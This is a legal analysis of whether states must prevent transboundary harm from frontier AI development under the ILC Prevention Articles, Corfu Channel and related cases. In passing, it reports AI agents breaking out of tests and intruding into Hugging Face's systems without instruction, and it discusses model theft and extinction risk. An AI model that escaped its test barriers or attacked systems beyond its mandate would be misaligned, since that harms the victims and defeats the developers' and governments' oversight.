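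When a model is deployed publicly, the danger comes from customers who misuse it and from agents that malfunction while working for them. The best evidence of this danger is the developers' own hazard thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Harm on that scale would surely be disastrous in the sense of Article 2. The framework reserved its "Critical" level for capabilities that could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and required safeguards for those models during development as well as before release. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI named Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity (*Path to Astra*, 2026). A company has commercial reasons not to call its own product dangerous, although a fearsome reputation can also attract customers.

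The designation concerns what Astra can do, not how likely someone is to do harm with it. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers access to the full abilities. A host government could argue that these safeguards take deployment outside the definition, but the same reasoning would exclude well-run nuclear reactors, where a disaster is very unlikely. The Commission counted nuclear activities among the ultrahazardous ones, whose danger rarely materialises but would be grave if it did. If good safeguards removed an activity from the articles, the articles would not require the state to check that the safeguards stayed good.

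A model that stays below a developer's threshold may still be hazardous. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced malicious groups, but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Developers set such thresholds for catastrophes, while under Article 2 a much smaller harm is enough to make an activity hazardous if that harm is likely.

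Theft is the hardest stage to classify. Someone who copied a model's parameters could run it in any country without the developer's filters. The UK test gives a rough idea of what the thief would have, since it also left the filters off, but no idea of how likely a theft is. An affected state would have to argue that storing such a model carries a low probability of disaster. Two people's choices also stand between the storage and the harm, or one person's choice twice: someone has to steal the model and someone has to use it. (When a developer publishes the parameters, nobody needs to steal them.)

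### Accidents and deliberate misuse

Host states will say that the harm comes from those later choices, not from the developer's activity. They can rely on the International Law Commission's commentary, which uses the example of stockpiled weapons. Stockpiling weapons does not in itself mean that anyone will use them in a war, so the articles do not treat such use as a consequence of the stockpile. But the risk that stored explosives will go off by accident does come from the stockpile.

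The case for calling AI development hazardous is stronger for accidents during training and testing than for deliberate misuse or theft. An agent that breaks out of a test is closer to the accidental explosion, while a criminal who uses a public model to shut down a hospital resembles the army that fires the weapons. The July incidents count as accidents because nobody had told the models to attack those targets. For misuse, an affected state would do better to rely on Corfu Channel, where Albania had to warn of mines that someone else had laid deliberately.

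Another objection, that training is only computation, is fair for a sealed run but not for one in which the model operates tools on a network. Even a sealed run can lead to an activity that the articles cover. Under Article 6, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), a state must require authorisation for any planned change that may bring an activity within the articles' scope. Connecting a finished model to the internet, or selling access to it, could be such a change, so a government might have to require authorisation for that step even if it accepted that the sealed run was harmless.

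### Thresholds instead of one label

The Commission's objection to lists would also apply to a single label for all frontier AI. Tran's examples of cross-border harm range from ChatGPT falsely linking an Australian mayor to a bribery scandal to AI systems escalating a nuclear conflict. These examples have little in common except the technology. "Frontier" is also a relative term, so a model can stop being frontier within months without becoming any safer.

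Capability thresholds are a better answer, because they depend on what a particular model can do. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from an advocacy group, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) if they are powerful enough to cause catastrophic harm, which it defines as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. It makes sense to use both a computing threshold and capability tests. A regulator can apply the computing threshold before training begins, but it measures the size of the training run rather than how dangerous the model is. Capability tests come closer to measuring danger, but they need a model to test, so their results arrive during or after training.

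The bill's liability rule is less useful for prevention because it treats frontier development as ultra-hazardous only once a model causes catastrophic harm. That may be a reasonable way to decide who pays, but under the Prevention Articles a government has to classify the activity while there is still time to take precautions. The bill's threshold for catastrophic harm is also far higher than the Articles' threshold of significant harm, so a government could use it to identify the most dangerous models but not to exempt the others.

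Fixed thresholds can also go out of date, which was one of the Commission's reasons for refusing a list. The commentary gives the example of a safe reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake, and also covers structures in which scientists later discover a weakness. Continuing to operate them would then be a hazardous activity even if building them was not. A model already on sale could likewise meet the definition when researchers find a way around its safeguards or customers connect it to tools its developer never tested.

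## Physical, cyber, informational and economic harm

A frontier model can harm people abroad without causing physical damage. Someone might use it to copy a ministry's files or sway an election, and its commercial success might put foreign translators out of work. A host state could argue that none of these harms falls under Article 1 of the Prevention Articles, which covers only harm that arises through the "physical consequences" of an activity.

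### Why the Articles stop at physical harm

Early in the project, members of the International Law Commission argued about which harms to include. Walton, in *Duties Owed* (2017), recounts that some wanted to cover restrictive economic policies and monetary activities. Others objected to making states answer for newspaper articles, currency devaluations or legitimate competition between industries. In 1983 Quentin-Baxter denied that anyone had meant to confine the topic to ecology, though he noted a general expectation that it would include physical uses of territory that cause physical harm abroad.

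The International Law Commission eventually adopted the physical condition to keep the subject manageable. According to its commentary, the aim was to exclude harm from a state's monetary, socio-economic and similar policies. The activity must have a physical quality, and the harm must result from that quality. A smelter that gives off fumes clearly meets this condition, but an AI agent that breaks into a foreign network may not. The affected state could argue that computers and the signals between them are physical, but the same argument would cover a central bank's decisions, which are also carried out by computers and which the Commission clearly meant to exclude.

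### Whether custom has the same limit

The Commission limited the Articles to physical harm for convenience, so the limit is little evidence of what states believe the law to be. Kreuzer (2024) argues in *The Harm Prevention Rule in Cyberspace* that customary law also covers non-physical harm. He points out that in 2000 the Netherlands told the Commission it doubted whether "physical" was broad enough. He also cites treaties on radio, including a 1927 convention that required states, as far as possible, to run their stations without interfering with other countries' communications. Radio interference stops a service from working without damaging equipment, as some cyber operations do.

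Costa Rica likewise holds, in its official position on cyberspace, that the duty to prevent transboundary harm extends to non-physical harm to persons, property or the environment.

The evidence for this wider custom is still thin. States may have signed the radio treaties because no general rule protected them. Kreuzer himself would like to see more *opinio juris*. He also argues that excluding non-physical harm would make the rule much less useful in practice in cyberspace, which is a reason to want a wider rule but does not show that states have accepted one.

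An affected state can avoid part of this problem by relying on Corfu Channel. Buchan's *Cyberspace, Non-State Actors and the Obligation to Prevent Transboundary Harm* describes a customary duty to prevent the use of cyber infrastructure in ways that injure other states' legal rights. Denmark refers more loosely to "legally protected interests". Under either wording, the affected state need not show physical damage, but it must still identify the right or interest that was injured.

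### How much harm is significant

Under the Commission's commentary, harm is significant if it has a real detrimental effect, measurable by objective standards, on something like health, industry, property, agriculture or the environment. States have to tolerate lesser effects. What counts as significant can change over time. Few governments in 1990 would have complained about a week without email, but today the same outage could stop much of a country's business.

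Some states set a threshold higher than "significant" harm for cyber operations. *Cyber due diligence in international law* (2022), a report from the Oxford research institute ELAC, quotes Finland as referring to "serious harm" and the Netherlands to "sufficiently serious adverse consequences". Denmark, by contrast, refers to "potentially significant harm". A state harmed by a cyber operation that relies on Corfu Channel may therefore have to show more damage than one that complains of fumes under the Prevention Articles.

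Kreuzer would first assess the scale and nature of the damage, then ask whether it has become a concern between states, with official protests as the best evidence. He also suggests that the harm is probably significant if a government would have broken a prohibition, such as the ban on using force, by doing the same thing itself. Michael Schmitt, who edited the *Tallinn Manual*, treats this test as a requirement. Kreuzer treats it only as an indication, because older cases such as Trail Smelter required injury but not a separate breach of law.

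### Pollution and deaths

Fumes from a data centre's gas turbines are the clearest case, because Trail Smelter applies directly. Harm from carbon dioxide and water use is harder to establish. *Extraterritorial Environmental Accountability of AI Data Centers*, a preprint on 247 projects announced between 2018 and 2025, estimates their first-year cross-border "leakage" at 21.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 1.78 billion litres of water. It claims that these volumes meet the threshold of "appreciable harm", but they measure emissions and water use rather than damage. The carbon dioxide is about 0.05% of the world's yearly emissions. The water would fill about 700 Olympic swimming pools, and using it harms another country only where the two share a source. Since the ICJ's 2025 climate opinion applies the duty to greenhouse gases, an affected state would do better to challenge how the host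 state regulates its emissions as a whole, including those from data centres.

If someone used a model to help make and release a pathogen, the resulting deaths would clearly be significant harm. The host state's best argument would be the one about stockpiled weapons, that the model supplied only information and the attacker's laboratory work caused the deaths. As with other deliberate misuse, the affected state would do better to rely on Corfu Channel. The dispute would then be about what the host government knew and whether it could have prevented the attack.

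### Disabled infrastructure

The harm is physical when a cyber attack burns out a generator or a patient dies because a hospital's systems are down. It is less clear how to classify the harm when a port closes for a week because its software has stopped, then reopens with nothing damaged.

The best argument for including such a case is that a port is worth little to anyone while it cannot operate. In 2011 the Council of Europe recommended that states take reasonable measures against "significant transboundary disruptions" to the internet's infrastructure, according to the explanatory memorandum that ELAC quotes. Germany said in 2021 that a substantial loss of function could violate a state's sovereignty even if it affected only software. A host state could answer that the Council's text is only a recommendation, and that Germany was discussing what states may not do to each other, not what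 they must stop private people from doing.

Kreuzer's comparison helps answer the second objection. If a government may not disable a foreign port, a private hacker who does so has caused harm that already counts as serious under international law. This argument works only against a host state that accepts Germany's view of sovereignty, which some governments reject. The comparison is stronger for hospitals, because Kreuzer thinks a state's ransomware attack on them might even count as a use of force, and every government accepts that international law prohibits force.

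### Walton's proposal for cyber attacks

Walton's proposal concerns low-intensity attacks, meaning those too mild to count as force or unlawful intervention, and it does not depend on a rule of sovereignty. Her main example is the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, which destroyed 3,000 computers and 800 servers. The United States blamed North Korea and said it had violated "international norms", but did not name any legal rule it had broken.

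Walton argues that the duty to prevent and redress transboundary harm covers cyberattacks whenever the damage exceeds what states normally tolerate. He includes non-physical damage, just as the domestic law of nuisance covers noise and smells. A state that carried out an attack would be liable however careful it had been, but it would be liable for an attack by private people only if it had not used due diligence. In both cases the state would first owe compensation, and it would break international law only if it did not pay. Until then, the victim state could not take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a state may use to make another state comply with its obligations.

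Under this scheme, the United States would owe due diligence for a private developer's model but would be liable without fault for an attack its own military carried out using such a model. The scheme is weakest where it holds that a state can owe compensation without breaking any rule. Walton cites the French jurist Alain Pellet, who concludes that custom does not support such liability outside environmental law. In later cases such as *Pulp Mills*, courts have also treated the lack of care as the breach. An affected state could use Walton's argument about non-physical damage without adopting the rest of her scheme.

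### Intrusion and data theft

Even Walton excludes intrusions that only extract information, so she would leave out the theft of records from the US government's personnel office, which mainly involved copying data. States have spied on one another for centuries without agreeing to ban espionage, which makes it difficult to argue that every theft of data is a legal injury.

But tolerance of spying by governments does not necessarily extend to a company's runaway software. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were not gathering intelligence for a state. An intrusion also costs the victim money even if every machine still works, because someone has to investigate it and secure the network again. Kreuzer counts loss of confidentiality as a form of cyber harm, alongside loss of function and physical destruction. An affected state's claim would be strongest if it could show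 measurable consequences, such as fraud committed with stolen health records. A claim based only on an agent having read some files would probably fail.

### Persuasion and elections

Tampering with a vote count is an attack on a government system, so the arguments about disabled infrastructure apply to it. Persuasion is different because it works through the voters' own choices.

Costa Rica provides the best authority for including informational harm. Its examples of non-physical harm are online incitement to violence, hostility or discrimination, and disinformation campaigns that harm individuals, whether or not they also violate another state's rights. It cites a 1936 convention in which states agreed to stop broadcasts that incited people in other countries to disorder or made certain false statements. Because the convention is a treaty, it is weak evidence of customary international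 law.

False information can lead to bodily harm. Tran imagines a company in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American model, and the chatbot gives patients wrong advice. If patients died, the harm would be as real as any from pollution. The effect of persuasion on an election is much harder to establish because nobody can observe how people would have voted without it, but the Commission's commentary requires harm to be objectively measurable.

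A host state could also object that a duty to prevent informational harm would license censorship. Kreuzer quotes a 2021 statement in which Iran claimed that states must control their technology companies and platforms, and that those that don't are responsible for violating the "sovereignty, security and public order" of others. On that view, the United States might breach international law if an American chatbot criticised Iran's rulers.

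Defenders of Costa Rica's position can argue that the significance threshold and human rights law prevent governments from using the no-harm rule to silence critics. The threshold helps if it requires measurable harm to people or property, because embarrassing a government causes no such harm. It helps much less if it depends on whether the matter has become a concern between states, because a government can create that concern by protesting.

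Human rights law offers more protection. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to receive and share information across borders, and allows only restrictions that are lawful and necessary for certain aims. The ICJ said in the Bosnian genocide case that a state with a duty to prevent something must still act within international law. Due diligence therefore cannot require a host state to suppress speech that the Covenant obliges it to protect. The Covenant also requires states to prohibit incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence, which supports Costa Rica's first example.

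However, this reply fits the two main host states poorly, because China has never ratified the Covenant and the United States joined with a reservation to the article on incitement. Disinformation also lacks an agreed legal definition. Kreuzer excludes harmful content from his concept of cyber harm and warns that it may be difficult to develop clear legal criteria for it. The case for covering incitement is reasonable, but a general duty to prevent AI systems from persuading foreign voters has little support.

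### Lost jobs and disturbed markets

The case for applying the no-harm rule is weakest for job losses from ordinary competition. If a state had to prevent them, it would need to restrain almost any successful exporter. The Commission's members had a similar concern when they objected to covering legitimate competition. The Trail tribunal refused to compensate even the shopkeepers whose lost trade could be traced to the smelter's fumes.

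The argument for including economic harm is that losing a livelihood can hurt people more than damage to an orchard. In 1955 the United States agreed to pay Japan for damage from its nuclear tests, and Walton notes that this covered damage to the Japanese fish market. But the market damage resulted from radioactive contamination, and the United States paid without accepting legal liability. Kreuzer also cites scholars who apply the no-harm rule to banking, tax and currency law, though Kenny's evidence on bank supervision makes it doubtful that states agree.

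An affected state has a better argument when its loss comes from crime or malfunction than when it comes from ordinary competition, because crime and malfunction interfere with something the law protects. An AI agent might flood a foreign stock exchange with false orders, for example, or steal a manufacturer's trade secrets. Kreuzer describes economic harm as an emerging category of significant cyber harm and uses violations of intellectual property and trade secrets to help assess it.

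### Many small harms

Suppose criminals use one model to commit 50,000 frauds abroad, with an average loss of $400. No single fraud is significant, but together they cost the victims $20 million.

Trail Smelter supports counting separate harms together. The tribunal considered damage to trees over six years, although the extent of the damage varied from year to year and place to place. Kreuzer applies the same reasoning to a long series of ransomware attacks, and notes that the United States and Australia have treated the cumulative harm from cyber operations as a security concern. The ICJ's climate opinion also supports this approach, because the Court applied the no-harm duty despite the objection that the harm was cumulative and global, according to a commentary on Völkerrechtsblog.

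Trail Smelter concerned one plant, while the frauds have many perpetrators. Whether this difference matters depends on what counts as the activity. If each fraud is a separate activity, none will ever reach the threshold, but if the activity is the developer's supply of the model, the losses can be added together. The second view makes more sense when the complaint is that a government failed to supervise the developer, but the frauds should then share a cause that the developer could have fixed, such as a missing safeguard. Otherwise a state could be held responsible for every crime committed with a phone made in its territory.

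Adding up losses across countries is harder to justify. If the victims live in 100 countries, the average loss per country is only $200,000. The climate opinion does not clearly allow one country to count another's losses, because greenhouse gases damage a climate that all states share, whereas each fraud hurts a separate victim. A country with thousands of victims of its own would have a better claim if it could prove that the model contributed to the frauds.

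## Whether creating a risk is a breach before any damage

Suppose an American company trains a model that can operate software tools on a network. Nobody has tested the barriers around the model, and federal officials know this and do nothing. The run puts other countries in danger but finishes after two months without incident. The United States has probably breached the no-harm rule if tolerating a serious risk is enough for a breach, but not if a breach requires damage.

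National legal systems have some rules that are breached by creating a risk and others that are breached only when damage occurs. A drunk driver who gets home without hurting anyone has committed an offence, but nobody can sue him for injuries.

Lawyers often confuse three questions about the no-harm rule: when the duty arises, when a state breaches it, and when the state owes compensation. The first and third have fairly clear answers. According to the ICJ's 2025 climate opinion, the duty arises when there is a risk of significant harm, even if no harm has occurred. Compensation covers a loss, so the affected state has to prove one. The dispute is about when a state breaches the duty, because a state can be under the duty for years before breaching it.

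### The case for breach without damage

When the International Law Commission (1998) provisionally adopted its draft articles on prevention, it explained that the duty to prevent applies before significant harm occurs, and that compensation often cannot restore what an accident has destroyed. It quoted an expert group that wanted states to prevent or abate "a significant risk" of harmful interference as well as the interference itself. A state with a duty to abate a risk breaches that duty if it leaves the risk in place, even before any damage occurs.

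The general law of state responsibility is consistent with this view. The International Law Commission (2001) adopted a separate set of articles on responsibility for wrongful acts of every kind. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. The article does not require damage. If the no-harm rule requires damage for a breach, that requirement has to come from the rule itself.

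The argument that creating a risk is itself a breach is stronger when the harm would be irreversible. In their joint dissent in Pulp Mills, Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma found a "preventive, rather than compensatory logic" especially convincing for such harm (quoted in Sulyok 2025, *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*). But a dissent is not law, and a preventive logic may mean only that the duty arises early, without making the creation of a risk a breach.

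In 2025, the ICJ came closer to accepting that a state can breach the rule before any damage occurs. It wrote that a state's failure to take appropriate action on emissions, such as failing to regulate emitters or assess environmental impacts, may be a wrongful act. In a passage on causation, it added that responsibility requires a wrongful act attributable to the state, "whether the act causes harm or not". Brunnée concludes from these passages together that a state can breach the duty without causing harm. She argues that harm was never an element of the duty, although Pulp Mills and a 2015 judgment about a Costa Rican road had seemed to require it.

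She may be right, but the opinion supports her less firmly than she suggests. The passage on causation restates the general law, under which damage is not a separate condition of responsibility. It leaves open whether a state breaches the no-harm rule before harm occurs. A few paragraphs earlier, the Court had described the wrongful act as conduct "causing significant harm to the climate system". It also declined to decide when a breach begins, because that depends on the facts of each case. And it had already found that emissions were causing significant harm, so it did not have to consider a risk that never led to harm.

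### Article 14(3) and the Genocide judgment

The main obstacle to treating the creation of a risk as a breach is Article 14(3) of the articles on state responsibility. It says that a state with a duty to prevent an event breaches that duty when the event occurs, and that the breach lasts as long as the event continues. The International Law Commission's commentary gives the example of Trail Smelter, where the breach continued for as long as the plant emitted pollution. Likewise, a government that let an AI agent keep attacking foreign systems would be in breach throughout the attack but, on this view, not before it began.

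The ICJ applied Article 14(3) in its 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia. It held that a state's duty to prevent genocide arises once the state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk that genocide will be committed. But a state that stands by when it could act breaches that duty only if someone begins to commit genocide or one of the related acts that the Genocide Convention prohibits. The Court therefore gave different answers to the first two questions, and a host state could argue for the same treatment under the no-harm rule.

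International law also generally distinguishes a wrongful act from the preparation for it. In the early 1990s, during a dispute with Hungary over a joint dam project, Czechoslovakia built works on its own territory to divert the Danube. The ICJ held that the breach occurred when Czechoslovakia diverted the river, because it could have abandoned the scheme until then. Some national legal systems let one party to a contract act as soon as the other definitively refuses to perform, even if performance is not yet due. The International Law Commission found no general equivalent in international law. Some rules prohibit threats or attempts, so a state breaches them as soon as it makes one, but nobody has written such a rule about endangering other states with software.

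Case law also favours the host state. Sulyok, who thinks a breach without damage is possible, acknowledged in May 2025 that no judgment had found one. This is true of the substantive duty to prevent harm, but courts have found breaches of procedural duties where no damage was proved. The ICJ's climate opinion of July 2025 did not change the position, because the Court was not judging any particular state.

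### Whether a duty of conduct escapes Article 14(3)

Because the no-harm rule is a duty of conduct, one could argue that Article 14(3) doesn't apply to it. If the wrong is negligence, a government commits it as soon as it is negligent, even if no damage follows. If a breach required damage, then of two equally negligent governments, only the one whose negligence led to damage would be in breach.

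This argument is incomplete because a court can require both carelessness and the disaster itself before it finds a breach. In its commentary on Article 14(3), the Commission described duties of prevention as usually requiring best efforts, so it had duties of conduct in mind. In 2007, the ICJ also called the duty to prevent genocide a duty of conduct, but still required that a genocide occur for there to be a breach.

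A better argument starts from the content of the rule, because when a breach occurs depends on the particular obligation, according to the same commentary. The Prevention Articles require states to minimise risk and to assess hazardous activities before authorising them. A government can fail in either duty on a particular day, whatever happens later. Article 14(3) concerns duties to prevent a given event, not duties to minimise or assess risk. The duty to prevent genocide that the Court considered in 2007 had no comparable list of precautions.

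This seems to be the best answer for environmental harm, at least where a court accepts that the relevant part of the Prevention Articles reflects custom. It is less helpful for AI, because an affected state may have to rely on Corfu Channel if a model has done non-environmental harm or someone has deliberately misused it. The duty in that case was only not to knowingly allow a state's territory to be used for acts against the rights of other states. Until someone commits or prepares such an act, it is hard to say what the government has allowed. Corfu Channel therefore covers more kinds of harm than the Prevention Articles, but gives less support to a claim about risk alone.

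### The road along the San Juan River

The best precedent for breach without proven damage is a case about a road Costa Rica built along the San Juan River. The river belongs to Nicaragua, but Costa Rica owns the right bank along part of its course. The road was 160 kilometres long, according to LatinNews' *World Court rules against Managua* (2015). Nicaragua sued in December 2011, alleging major environmental damage. The Court joined the case to an earlier one in which Costa Rica complained that Nicaragua had sent troops into Costa Rican territory and was dredging the river.

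In *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2015), the International Court of Justice held that due diligence required Costa Rica to find out, before building a road, whether it risked significant harm across the border. If it did, Costa Rica had to carry out an environmental impact assessment. The Court found such a risk because the project was large and close to the river, clearing trees could cause erosion, natural disasters were possible in the area, and two wetlands of international importance lay nearby.

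Costa Rica had no evidence that it had considered the question before construction. The Court found no emergency that justified building at once, so it did not decide whether an emergency could ever excuse a state from making an assessment. Costa Rica produced studies later, but the Court held that the duty required an evaluation beforehand and found Costa Rica in breach.

Nicaragua failed to prove significant harm to the shape of the riverbed, navigation, its dredging programme, water quality or wildlife. Experts' models and estimates suggested that the road contributed at most 2% of the river's sediment, and measurements did not show a significant effect on sediment levels. The Court therefore concluded that Costa Rica had not breached its substantive duty to prevent harm, even though it had found that Costa Rica built a risky road without checking the risk.

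Nicaragua received only a declaration that Costa Rica had acted wrongfully. The judges refused compensation because there was no significant harm, and found no grounds to order Costa Rica to stop a continuing wrong. They also rejected a request to bar Costa Rica from future development along the river without an environmental impact assessment.

Costa Rica's dredging claim failed because Nicaragua's programme had not created a risk of significant harm to Costa Rica, so Nicaragua did not have to assess it. Costa Rica had not proved any actual harm either. Nicaragua did have to compensate Costa Rica for material damage from digging channels and stationing troops on Costa Rican territory, but because it had violated Costa Rica's sovereignty. A state that complains about a missing assessment therefore has to show that the activity created a risk of significant harm.

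Brunnée finds this separation of procedure from substance unconvincing. The Court had said in Pulp Mills that a state does not exercise due diligence if it fails to assess a project that may do significant damage. If the duty to prevent harm requires due diligence, a state that skips the assessment has breached that duty as well as a procedural rule. Her reasoning is sound, and the climate opinion supports it by describing prevention as having both substantive and procedural elements. But the Court kept the two apart in its 2015 judgment, which decided an actual dispute.

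### Sulyok's three scenarios

Sulyok divides prevention into two dimensions. The backward-looking dimension requires a state to answer for harm that has already happened, and courts have enforced it repeatedly. The forward-looking dimension requires a state to act on a risk. Sulyok considers it equally binding and sets out three ways it might limit solar geoengineering.

In the first scenario, prevention works as a ban on deploying the technology, at least until states can rule out harm to other countries with certainty. Sulyok points out that treaties already prohibit some technologies outright, such as biological weapons. She also cites the European Union's AI Act, which bans certain uses of AI because they could harm individuals.

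The second scenario permits geoengineering if states build legal safeguards into its development. In 2021 the International Law Commission adopted non-binding guidelines on protecting the atmosphere. Under these guidelines, states that modify the atmosphere on a large scale should act with prudence and caution, disclose the activity fully and assess its environmental impact. Sulyok warns that "prudence" and "transparency" are hard to define for a particular project, and that negotiations over more exact standards are slow and may weaken them. The scenario also assumes that someone could deploy geoengineering without harming other countries, which some scientists dispute.

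Under the third reading, the law deals only with side effects. A state may go ahead if it takes steps to make harm less likely or less severe, including at least an impact assessment. Sulyok rejects this reading because it would leave the forward-looking duty with almost no content. She relies partly on the Genocide judgment, in which the ICJ held that a state cannot have met a duty to prevent something in which it actively took part. This supports her argument more strongly when a government sprays the particles itself than when it merely fails to supervise a private company. On the timing of a breach, the same judgment supports the opposing view.

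### A reckless training run that ends safely

The answer for the American training run differs across the three scenarios. The table compares that run with one in which the developer tested the barriers and officials checked the results.

| Scenario | Careful run that ends safely | Reckless run that ends safely |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Breach, unless harm abroad could be ruled out | Breach |
| Safeguards | No breach | Breach, because officials let the run go ahead without safeguards |
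| Side effects only | No breach | Breach only if nobody assessed a risk of significant harm beforehand |

The ban is a poor fit because it treats a careful government almost as harshly as a reckless one, and because the Prevention Articles are based on the assumption that a hazardous activity can remain lawful while the state controls its risks. Sulyok's case for a ban is stronger for geoengineering, whose effects would inevitably cross borders, than for AI training, since most training runs have no direct effect abroad.

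The second scenario makes the most sense for AI because it makes breach depend on what the government did while it could still influence the outcome. On this view, the United States would be in breach from the time it should have required the company to test the barriers. A host state could cite the Danube case to argue that everything before an escape is only preparation. That argument works for the months when the company was buying chips and could still have cancelled the run. But once a model is operating behind untested barriers, other countries are already exposed to the risk, and the officials' failure to act is not preparation.

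Even a court that went no further than the road case could find a breach if the run had carried a risk of significant harm and nobody had assessed it. The fact that the run ended safely would not be a defence, just as the lack of proven harm did not excuse Costa Rica. The affected state would still have to prove how risky the run was. That could be difficult, since the company would hold most of the records and the absence of harm might reflect either safety or luck.

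A state that sued before any damage occurred would also gain little from winning. According to the climate opinion, a state must stop a wrongful act and, where appropriate, promise not to repeat it, even if the act has caused no harm. But the training run would be over by the time a court ruled, so an order to stop would be useful only if the government's failure was continuing, for instance because developers could still start such runs without testing anything. A court might also just declare the breach, as the International Court of Justice did in 2015.

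### When a catastrophe leaves nobody to claim

For ordinary accidents, the timing of the breach may matter little in practice. A government that expects to pay for a $1 billion accident has a reason to prevent it, even if it breaches no rule until the accident happens.

That incentive disappears if the disaster would destroy the countries that could claim. If an AI system caused human extinction, the risk that concerns Druzin and colleagues, no state would be left to claim or pay compensation, and no court would be left to hear the case. Under a strict reading of Article 14(3), the state of origin would breach its duty only when the damage occurred, too late for the breach to have any legal consequences. A lesser catastrophe could cause a similar problem if a small country did not survive as a functioning state, or if the damage exceeded what the state of origin could pay. A duty that other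 states can enforce only after the damage therefore offers almost no protection against these risks.

A host state can fairly object that this explains why the law should recognize a breach before damage occurs, but does not show that it does. It can also object that such a rule could be abused. A state may take countermeasures only against a wrongful act, so if creating a risk were itself wrongful, China could declare an American training run reckless and suspend trade obligations it owes the United States, or the United States could do the same to China. Experts disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and each government would choose the forecasts that suited it.

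The danger is smaller if the breach depends on specific failures rather than on a forecast alone. Other states could not easily establish whether a run had a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster. They could more easily establish whether anyone had tested the barriers, whether the government had required an assessment, and whether officials had ignored a warning. They would still need evidence that the activity was dangerous enough to call for those precautions.

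## What a state must know, and what it must do when experts disagree

A government cannot guard against a danger it has no reason to suspect, so an affected state has to show what officials in the state of origin knew. Lawyers distinguish actual knowledge, which officials had, from constructive knowledge, which they ought to have had. An American regulator has actual knowledge if it reads a report that the barriers around an AI test are failing, and constructive knowledge if it leaves the report unopened in its inbox.

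Even the best experts a state consults may contradict each other. In that case, the precautionary approach requires the state to act on plausible signs of serious harm without waiting for scientific certainty.

### How the Court inferred what Albania knew

Corfu Channel is still the leading case on proof of knowledge. Albania denied knowing about the mines, and Britain had no document or confession to contradict it. Britain's main witness, a naval officer named Kovacic, testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto two Yugoslav minesweepers. In *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), the ICJ found this insufficient because his evidence did not show where the mines ended up and the rest of his account was hearsay.

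The Court then considered Albania's behaviour, which suggested to the judges that the government knew about the mines and wanted to keep the circumstances secret. An officer who had commanded the coastal defences just before the explosions testified that the look-out posts had orders to report every movement in the channel. After British sweepers found the minefield, Albania complained twice to the United Nations about British ships but never protested that someone had mined its waters. Albania also opened no inquiry into the explosions, although Greece immediately appointed a commission to investigate them.

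Together with the experts' visibility tests, these facts persuaded the Court that nobody could have laid the mines without the Albanian government's knowledge. The Court inferred actual knowledge, but held that such inferences must "leave no room for reasonable doubt". *Dissenting opinion by Judge Krylov* questions whether indirect evidence can establish one state's responsibility towards another at all. If his view had prevailed, an affected state could almost never prove what a foreign government knew about an AI developer, because the emails and test results would all be in the other country.

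An affected state can also use the judgment before any trial. According to the ICJ, a state asked about a wrongful act committed on its territory cannot simply reply that it knows nothing. Up to a point, it may have to say how it used "the means of information and inquiry at its disposal". If a Californian model attacked Kenyan hospitals, Kenya could ask the US government what federal officials had asked the developer and what they had learned. A refusal to answer would not shift the burden of proof, but a court could draw inferences from it, as the ICJ did from Albania's silence about the minefield.

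### What officials should have found out

Albania lost partly because it had watched the channel so closely. The Court's experts said that coastguards keeping a normal look-out must have noticed the minelayers, and Albania's statements about its look-out posts were strong evidence that they kept one. Knowledge would have been harder to prove if the government had left its coast unwatched. If only actual knowledge counted, governments would have a reason not to look. A country that set up an institute to test frontier models would expose itself to claims that a country without one could avoid.

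A constructive knowledge standard, which also covers what a state should have known, removes this advantage. Corfu Channel supports the standard only indirectly. The Court said that control of territory does not by itself show that a state knew, or ought to have known, of a wrongful act there. It would have had little reason to add "ought to have known" if only actual knowledge mattered. The 2007 Genocide judgment supports the standard more clearly, because it held that the duty to prevent genocide also binds a state that should normally have learned of a serious risk. Not every government accepts this standard for cyber operations. New Zealand, for example, would require actual knowledge.

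The ICJ went further in its climate opinion, saying that due diligence requires states to "actively pursue the scientific information necessary" to assess how likely and how serious a harm is. The standard of care can rise as knowledge improves. Foster's *Stringent due diligence under customary international law* counts the search for information as one of seven elements the Court used to decide what due diligence requires.

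The Court made an exception for states that lack the means to obtain scientific information or to act on it. This exception might help a small country that rents out a data centre and has no AI specialists in its government. The United States and China, home to most frontier developers, could hardly rely on it.

A state's duty is to inquire, and no inquiry can reveal everything. Even the developers cannot yet answer some questions about how their models will behave. A government would have a good defence if it had asked sensible questions and received false answers, but not if it had never asked.

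A host state could object that the Court was writing about the climate, where the information comes from public science rather than a company's confidential tests. Human rights law gives some support to a wider duty. Druzin and colleagues cite *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), in which the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had violated the right to private and family life by failing to evaluate an industrial risk seriously and inform the public. Romania owed that duty under a treaty and not to another state, so the case is only an analogy. But the court did treat a failure to investigate a private business as the government's own wrong.

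### How specific the foresight must be

An American official could plausibly say that nobody had predicted anything like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. An affected state would answer that people had predicted for years that models might escape from tests. The two sides would be describing the same event at different levels of detail, and the outcome of a case could depend on how much detail the law requires a state to have foreseen.

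Corfu Channel supports the official less than it first appears to. Albania knew about a particular minefield in a particular lane, but its duty was to warn ships, and a government can't give a useful warning about mines without knowing roughly where they are. Supervising a hazardous activity requires less detailed knowledge. In the San Juan road case, the ICJ inferred the risk from general features of the project and its surroundings, without asking whether Costa Rica could have predicted which slope would collapse.

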